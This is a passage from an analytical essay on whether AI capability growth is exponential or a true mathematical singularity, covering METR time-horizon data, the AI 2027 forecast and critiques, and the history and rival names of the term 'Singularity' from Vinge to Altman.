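A steady rise on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, so the horizon doubled every seven or eight months. These figures are close to METR's own, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured.

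The index therefore looks like two exponentials joined in 2024. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The increase from 14 points a year could be a sign of acceleration, or it could come from the different version of the index and the shorter period.

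### Doublings that keep getting shorter

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. Its forecast of the time horizon included a super-exponential option in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next ones take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the total is

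$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40$$

After 40 months the horizon is infinite. A rule that sounds like a mild adjustment to the exponential is therefore a blow-up.

The forecasters had several reasons to expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. The doublings had been getting faster since 2024. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. Finally, an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, which an exponential never reaches. This is possible even if the system's ability is finite, because the horizon is a comparison with people. But this last reason doesn't show that doubling times would shorten steadily, since the horizon could also follow an exponential for years and then shoot up at the end.

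In a long critique of the forecast published in 2025, the blogger titotal objected that the starting horizon has very little effect on the result. This happens because the sum above contains only the lengths of the doublings. The curve reaches tasks of a working month after about 22 months if it starts from one hour, and after about 35 months if it starts from one second. Starting 3,600 times lower therefore adds only 13 months, whereas with constant four-month doublings it would add nearly four years. titotal also objected that the curve matched the historical data poorly when run backwards and that the arguments for it were mostly conceptual. The objection to the formula is sound and means that most of the forecast came from the assumed 10%, but it doesn't show that the doublings will stay the same length.

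The super-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, and it seems to have been off by only months. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took this as strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would close an eightfold gap in time. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026, though measurements at the edge of METR's tasks may be unreliable.

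The forecasters first moved their dates later, then earlier again. By November 2026 Kokotajlo was saying that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of their update but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%.

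The Epoch index doesn't rule out the 10% rule either. Suppose the rule had applied since late 2024 and the index had risen by an average of 14 points a year over the following two years. The first doubling of the horizon would then have taken about 5.4 months, and the index would have risen by 15 to 16 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI's figure is 16.4. A steady rise would have given 14, so the two curves differ by less than two points a year over that period, even though the curve that follows the 10% rule becomes infinite in the spring of 2029 and the steady one never does.

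### Figures from inside the companies

Clearer signs of acceleration come from unreleased models. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research.

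The result depends partly on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that, using only public models, one could argue that progress was steady apart from a single step up at Claude Mythos. An earlier estimate from Anthropic, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7. METR adds that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

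Even if the factor of 1.9 is exactly right, it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because it only compares the average pace before one date with the average pace after it. A switch to a steeper exponential in October 2025 would give that result, and so would growth that accelerated all along. Distinguishing between them requires measuring the pace in several successive periods, precisely enough to show whether it is still rising.

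OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on real research work instead of benchmark tasks. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If one fits an S-shaped curve like METR's to the two figures for each month, the length of task that agents complete 35% of the time grew about 3.6-fold in those seven months, doubling every 3.8 months. But on the same curves, the length they complete 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

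This calculation is crude because the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, using OpenAI's more detailed figures and adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also got 16 minutes for an 80% success rate. He gives 9 minutes for Google. Predictions based on the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, and he concludes that benchmark charts badly overstate both the level and the growth of what AI can do in practice. He is right about high reliability, but at lower success rates the same OpenAI data show growth about as fast as METR's. The mix of tasks also changed. Staff may have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

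### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Chess shows the same difficulty more simply. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo rating points each year, and Thorstad used this as an example of merely linear improvement. Ord replies that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's *strength*. If one player has three times the strength of another, the stronger player's odds of winning are three to one. On the usual scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength, so a program that gains 100 points a year becomes about 1.8 times as strong each year. The same progress is linear in rating and exponential in strength, and nothing about chess makes either description more correct.

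Taking a logarithm can therefore remove acceleration. It turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into a plain exponential. But it can't remove a blow-up, because if a quantity grows without bound by some date, its logarithm does too. Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures meets the blow-up condition, so does the other. A singularity can therefore be found using either a measure or its logarithm, though it is harder to see on the logarithm. When the hyperbola $10/(10-t)$ passes 1,000, just before its blow-up, its natural logarithm is only 6.9.

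Measures with a maximum are different. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and this reliability rises by two percentage points a month. The average number of tasks per failure is one divided by the failure rate:

| Month | Reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

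The last column follows the hyperbola $50/(5-t)$, although the system improves by the same two points every month. Ord makes this comparison with the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. He calls such a blow-up a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had singularities at the centre and the outer edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came from their choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remains in any coordinates.

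METR's time horizon resembles the mean time between failures. If it became infinite, as in month 40 of the AI 2027 curve, AI systems would do tasks like those in METR's collection with perfect reliability at any length. They might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and a later system might solve harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite horizon also wouldn't make the next round of research instantaneous, since the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of completing them.

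In the November results, the trend on checkable tasks continued, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A blow-up in checkable tasks therefore need not spread to work that depends on judgement.

### A singularity on a Tuesday

How easily a fitted curve can produce a date is clear from Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post with a serious statistical lesson. Pedersen took five series: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. To each he fitted the hyperbola

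$$y(t) = \frac{k}{t_s - t} + c$$

Here $t_s$ is the date of the singularity, and $k$ and $c$ set the scale and starting level of each series. For any chosen $t_s$, an ordinary straight-line fit gives the best $k$ and $c$, so one can try many dates and keep the one with the smallest error.

When Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to all five series together, the best singularity date was always the latest one he allowed. A hyperbola whose singularity is very far away is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. He then looked at each series separately for a date that fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the best date is again the latest one allowed, while dropping any other series does not change the result. The Copilot series has only two points, so a hyperbola can fit it perfectly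 whatever the date. When a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

His measurements don't show, as he concludes, that human excitement about AI is heading for a singularity or that the machines are improving at a constant rate. The price series looked straight because he had taken its logarithm, and a straight line on a log scale means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't follow a hyperbola for long.

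The test for a singularity is also too easy to pass, because any series that curves upward can pass it. Take a quantity that doubles every two years, with values of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 2 and 4. The hyperbola $24/(8-t) - 2$ goes through all three points exactly and becomes infinite in year 8. In year 6 the quantity is 8, but the hyperbola gives 10. Fitting a new hyperbola to the latest three points moves the singularity to year 10. Repeating the fit every two years will always put the singularity four years after the latest point. The number of papers may be growing exponentially too, and Pedersen did not compare his hyperbola with an exponential.

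### What finite data cannot settle

Better measurements would help with many of these problems, but they can't solve one that Ord identifies. Whether a curve blows up depends on its growth at every level up to infinity, so no finite record can confirm or rule out a blow-up without an assumption about the form of the curve.

The table compares three curves that all start with a horizon of one hour and a first doubling of 4 months. In the first column, every doubling takes 4 months. In the second, the doublings take 36/9, 36/10, 36/11 months and so on (4, 3.6, 3.27, ...). The horizon then grows double-exponentially, but it is finite at every date because the doubling times have an infinite sum. The third column follows the AI 2027 rule, in which each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before.

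| Month | Constant doublings | Double exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 10.4 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 270 hours | 420 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 25,000 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 166,000 hours | infinite |

After a year, the ramp and the blow-up differ by less than 2%, and both are about 30% above the exponential, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. Two years of good data could probably distinguish the exponential from the other two. Distinguishing the ramp from the blow-up would take longer, and by the time the gap was obvious, the horizon would be far beyond any task that METR could pay people to complete.

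As with population, assuming a formula allows stronger conclusions. If growth follows the power-law equation, a measured feedback exponent above 1 implies a singularity. Without that assumption, Ord still counts such a measurement as limited evidence for a singularity, since the exponent might not stay above 1. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time. Even this may not be enough near the border between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't, because tiny differences decide the outcome and all the available measures of AI capability are rough.

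## Why the word Singularity survived

If AI progress turns out to be a ramp, many people will probably still call it the Singularity. Few people who use the word ever meant a blow-up. Vernor Vinge, who did more than anyone to associate it with AI, rejected that meaning. Several people who shared his expectations looked for a better name, but none of their suggestions replaced his.

### Where the word came from

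The first use that Vinge knew of is in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and human life were changing ever faster, as if approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines or any quantity that might become infinite.

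In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual work could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, but didn't call it a singularity. He gave no growth rule, so his argument is consistent with either a blow-up or a ramp, depending on how hard each improvement is to find.

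Vinge combined the two ideas. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he says he first used the word in print in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage, which compares the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Nobody can see through the centre of a black hole, and Vinge thought that science-fiction writers could likewise no longer realistically imagine an interstellar future.

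In his better-known 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He also described the change as an "exponential runaway", although exponential growth, taken literally, is a ramp rather than a mathematical singularity.

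Vinge (2005) later explained his choice of word in a talk. He said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing has to become infinite there. He is right, since a V-shaped graph has a singularity at its tip, where the slope changes abruptly but the height is finite. But a smooth ramp such as an exponential has no point where regularity is lost, so even Vinge's broader definition fits a sudden break in history better than a steady acceleration.

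Kurzweil made the word famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he applied it to the exponential growth of information technology. In a conversation with the philosopher Max More, published as *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he had already dated the Singularity to around 2045. The formula he gave there for computing power is a double exponential, which is finite at every date and has no special point in 2045. By that formula, a thousand dollars buys 2.69 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2044, and 2.73 times as much in 2046 as in 2045. He chose the date by judging when several technologies, including biotechnology and nanotechnology, would have matured.

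### Nine meanings, or three

The word picked up so many definitions that Sandberg sorted them into nine:

| Meaning | What has to happen | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
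| Superintelligence | Someone creates an intelligence greater than ours | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes next | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | Modis |
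| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | few, if any |

Only the last meaning requires a blow-up. Sandberg mentions a possible exception to "few, if any", the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe. But anyone inside that universe would experience the approach to its end as lasting for ever.

Some of the other meanings of "Singularity" don't require acceleration. Sandberg describes a model by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line. People barely notice differences between machines far below human level, so progress seems slow until machines cross the narrow human range, and then it seems sudden.

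The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a simpler division in 1998. He separated *verticality* (extremely fast technological progress), *superintelligence* and *unpredictability*. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether the definition required them all. He asked what we should say if progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could foresee the results. Either there would have been no singularity, or there would have been one and Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but he thought people would misunderstand one another if they left it open. Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which implies that the steepness of the curve isn't part of the concept.

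### Kelly against Kurzweil

In early 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized Kurzweil's version in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of The Technium, his online book in progress. One of Kelly's four objections was that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily bring the immortality Kurzweil hoped for. Another was that it might never arrive, because a mind can be clever enough to imagine a greater mind without being able to build one. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant, he wrote, but it can't make something smarter than itself, and people may be in the same position.

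Kelly's third objection was mathematical. Kurzweil had plotted major events in evolution and technology, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The events lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line ended about thirty years before the present, but when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, it implied a singularity at that moment. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity in 1800.

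Suppose each gap between major events on such a line is a tenth of the time left until the present. A million years ago the next event was 100,000 years away, a thousand years ago it was 100 years away, and a month ago it was three days away. Infinitely many events then fit in before today, and their frequency follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity on the day someone draws the chart. Since nobody sees an event on the scale of the invention of writing every three days, the date must come from how the chart is constructed. It measures time backwards from the present, and people also tend to list recent events in finer detail.

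Kelly's claim about Franklin depends on that second habit. If the events in this example were fixed and really converged on 2006, Franklin would have seen the gaps stop shrinking at about 20 years, and his line would have bent. To draw a straight line, he would have had to choose his own list, with more events from the eighteenth century. Kelly also mistakes the straight line for a sign of exponential growth. An exponential is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. On Kurzweil's chart, where both axes are logarithmic, gaps that shrank exponentially would level off towards the present.

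Kelly argued that an exponential on an ordinary graph always seems to turn vertical at the end of the chart, the same illusion that produces the knee. He called the singularity "a traveling mirage" that moves along with the observer. This is correct for an exponential, but it doesn't apply to a curve with a feedback exponent above 1, which blows up at a fixed date however the graph is drawn. Kelly began by describing computers that design better computers, a process that might follow such a curve, but he treated it as an exponential without asking how strong the feedback was.

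Kelly's fourth objection, which he thought the most important, was that people can't perceive such a transition while living through it. The early humans who gradually acquired language would not have noticed a break, and only their descendants could see how much had changed. When he described this to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she compared it to waking up, which a dreamer understands only afterwards. He therefore expected life over the next hundred years to feel ordinary.

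Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded most of the mathematics, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He rejected Drum's extension as "utterly invalid", because a trend can be extended only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only if some technology is available to sustain it. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that his own log-log chart, titled *Countdown to Singularity*, shows past acceleration but gives no date for the singularity.

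He argued, however, that smooth growth can still bring dramatic change. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth along a curve of the same shape took the network from 10 million computers to 20, 40 and 80 million, and this transformed society.

Finally, Kurzweil said that the word had never referred to a point of infinity. The metaphor was the *event horizon*, the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Nothing is infinite there, but an outsider can't easily see past it. He softened the comparison by adding that information might leak out of a black hole after all, and that people could use their intelligence to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

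Kurzweil's reply answers Kelly but changes the word's meaning. In a black hole, the singularity is at the centre, and physicists don't regard the event horizon as a true singularity. Kurzweil had also described the metaphor differently four years earlier, in the conversation with More. He said then that a Singularity seen as a "wall" implied infinite change, and he compared it to an event horizon at which density is infinite. By 2006 he had dropped the infinity and kept only the difficulty of seeing past the horizon.

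In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean a change too deep to foresee. Vinge had meant something close to that since 1983, so Kurzweil didn't invent the meaning to escape Kelly's criticism. But Max More had pointed out in 2002 that a limit on foresight has no fixed date, because it moves forward as people do. Kurzweil had agreed that changes nobody can follow today may be comprehensible when they happen. The world of 2046 might then be hard to imagine in 2006 but fairly easy to imagine in 2045. The reply therefore justifies using the word for a change too deep to foresee from the present, but not for a point on a curve.

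### Spike, surge, transcendence and takeoff

Several writers proposed names without the mathematical connotations. The Australian writer Damien Broderick called his 1997 book *The Spike*, because the curve of technology looks like a spike on a graph. Kelly thought that critics used this name to hint at the Christian apocalypse, but Broderick took the idea seriously. *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) introduced the name to Kurzweil's readers but had little effect on what they called the event. By 2012 even Broderick was writing "a Singularity" first and adding "what I have called the Spike".

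More preferred "surge", writing in 1998 that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligent machine would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so its effects on the world would be continuous. By 2002 he no longer treated the two words as opposites. He listed "Singularity as Surge" as one of three kinds of Singularity, in which technology transforms human life "rapidly but not discontinuously" and the rate of change need not come anywhere near infinity. He used "surge" again in a set of scenarios in 2009 and a series of essays in 2025, but few others adopted it.

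More's 1998 remark comes from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection edited by Hanson, who invited 34 people to comment on the idea; thirteen did. One of them, Peter McCluskey, proposed renaming it "the transcendence" or "the transcension" because he worried that the mathematical associations of "singularity" led people to expect a jump instead of an S-curve. Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He liked "the transcendence", though he noted its religious associations. Neither name replaced "singularity". Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted comments from eight of the contributors under the same title, but not McCluskey's.

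Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had published one of Vinge's novels electronically, made the most persistent attempt to replace the word. Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, objected that the path through such a change is continuous, and that nobody could point to the second at which language became capable of Shakespeare. He considered the term wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. Readers suggested "technological phase change", "tipping point" and "the Emergence", and Broderick again proposed "the Spike".

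Four years later, Templeton (2008), in *Better word than "singularity" – "The Takeoff"*, rejected Broderick's word because a spike falls as sharply as it rises. He proposed "the takeoff" instead, as people already spoke of a hard or soft takeoff. It is the only rival that has done well, though people use it alongside "singularity" rather than in place of it. AI researchers now commonly use "takeoff speeds" to discuss how fast the transition would be, and many have gone back to Good's "intelligence explosion" for the feedback loop itself.

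### Felten's critique and recent uses

The computer scientist Ed Felten took the word literally in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He wrote that a true singularity in machine intelligence would need growth faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect this. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially, and that even super-exponential growth doesn't always reach infinity.

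Felten is right about the last point, which people often overlook, but his other claims are too strong. Kremer had given a theoretical reason for such growth in 1993, and economists have since derived blow-ups from models of automated research. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano challenged the claim about nature and society by pointing to the long acceleration of population and output. He agreed that growth rates can't keep rising forever, but thought the useful question was whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year. He expected most people to count it as a singularity if growth rates rose very much.

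Another reader objected that the Singularity is the point at which machines surpass people and can build better machines, however fast they improve. Felten had expected an objection like this. He had ended his post by asking what the Singularity is if it isn't literally a singularity, and left the answer for a later post.

The word is still used loosely. Economists who study blow-ups use it literally, but Nordhaus used it for an acceleration that stays finite at every date. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He also described progress as a smooth exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly had used nearly the same observation to argue that there is no singularity.

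### Why it lasted

Most of the evidence about why the word survived comes from people who argued over it, and it shows more about why they liked the word than about why others copied them. Kurzweil's bestseller, which had the word in its title, probably did more to keep it in use than any argument about its meaning. This explanation is the simplest and among the best supported. Templeton, who had advised against the term, reported in 2008 that the book had given it a big boost and left people more attached to it than before. One of Templeton's readers had already told him in January 2006 that the word was too well established to replace.

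The word also names several claims at once, so it can survive the refutation of any one of them. When Kelly attacked the idea of an infinity, Kurzweil defended the idea of a horizon instead. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) ran into the same problem in the email discussion that followed the 1998 comments. Hanson complained that many people saw some big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He tried to keep everyone to Vinge's version, but gave up when Vinge restated it. Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The word's many meanings are well documented, but the idea that they kept it in use is an inference from exchanges like these.

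Vinge's explanations show that he adopted the word because it suggests a limit on prediction. Physics gives some support for this use. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity in a black hole "our ability to predict the future would break down". It is much less clear whether superhuman intelligence would have the same effect. The computer scientist Hal Finney pointed out in the email discussion that even insects predict some of what people do, since a butterfly that flies away from large animals often escapes capture. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, thought that anyone who defined the Singularity by superhuman achievement would have to say that it had already happened, because companies build aircraft that no single person fully understands. Under such criticism, Vinge settled for the milder claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would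 be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This is easier to defend, but a less dramatic word could describe it.

Some people kept the word because their equations really do contain a singularity. Kurzweil's cautious model assumes that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, which gives an exponential. But if the money spent on computing rises with knowledge too, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge. With the constants left out, his version is

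$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W^2 + 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \tan t$$

The tangent becomes infinite when $t$ reaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57 units of time. Kurzweil was struck by how easily the formulas produce such a result, though he assumed that reality would stop just short of it. Andreas Ehn, one of Templeton's readers, made the same calculation as Solomonoff, in which computing speed becomes infinite after four years, and called the result "a true singularity, worthy of the name". He acknowledged that this required a big assumption, that there are no physical limits. This defence therefore persuaded some users of the word, but it can't explain why the word stayed popular with Vinge and others who rejected infinity.

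People on all sides said the word appealed to the imagination. In 1998, More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with Christian hopes about the end of the world, and called it a wonderful plot device. Templeton's reader of 2006 liked the sound of "The Singularity", with its capital letter and definite article. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. These remarks show that the idea attracts people, but no one in these debates established that a plainer name would have attracted fewer.

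The remaining explanation is that the shape of the curve makes no practical difference once it is steep enough. In what Vinge calls a *soft takeoff*, the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a *hard takeoff*, it happens in perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning. In 1998 he thought a hard takeoff most likely, although he hoped for a soft one. Neither requires a blow-up or a jump. An exponential that doubles every ten hours rises a thousandfold in 100 hours and is finite at every moment, but no parliament could pass a law in that time. Brian Atkins made this point against Templeton in 2004, writing that if everything changed within a 75.8-hour period, people could later say exactly when it had happened, and the word would come very close to its mathematical roots.

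Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2, the doubling that starts eight years before the blow-up takes four years, the next takes two, and the one after that takes one, so the takeoff is slow even though the curve becomes infinite. An overnight switch from today's growth rate to a doubling every year would be a fast takeoff, although output would never become infinite.

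The test therefore separates gradual from sudden change, whatever happens to the curve in the end. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, because companies will probably build slightly weaker systems, with slightly smaller effects, before they build the most powerful ones. Yudkowsky has argued that the decisive abilities could arrive before AI has had much visible effect on the economy. Both allow for extremely rapid progress and disagree mainly about how much warning people will get.

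That disagreement limits the claim that a ramp is as bad as a jump. In the hyperbolic example, output finishes its four-year doubling two years before the one-year doubling begins. Two years is a short warning, but a jump would give none. The comparison therefore holds only for the last stretch of a ramp or for a ramp that starts abruptly. The claim is also mostly conjecture as an explanation of why people kept the word. The best evidence for it is Atkins's defence and Christiano's guess about what people would count as a singularity.

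### What the word costs

Sandberg found that the term had led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and could "hence be ignored as unphysical". They dismiss the term's eight other meanings because the mathematical one is implausible. Felten was more careful, but people who read only his title will learn only that the mathematical version is implausible.

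Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and expect everything to change at a single moment. In 2002, More worried about what he called a "Future Rapture", especially among people who set a specific date for the Singularity and considered it inevitable. He already knew advocates of longer life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil also disliked this passivity, but suggested that people might have an inborn desire for salvation because the Singularity is coming. More didn't find this plausible, and asked who could have given them such a desire.

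A third drawback of the word comes from the meaning Vinge cared about most, unknowability. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, there is no reason to plan for it. Hanson and Bostrom complained in 1998 that this supposed unknowability had become a mental block, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to end discussions. Vinge still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond us, but he agreed that people should speculate about them. He wrote that if the takeoff was soft, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so".
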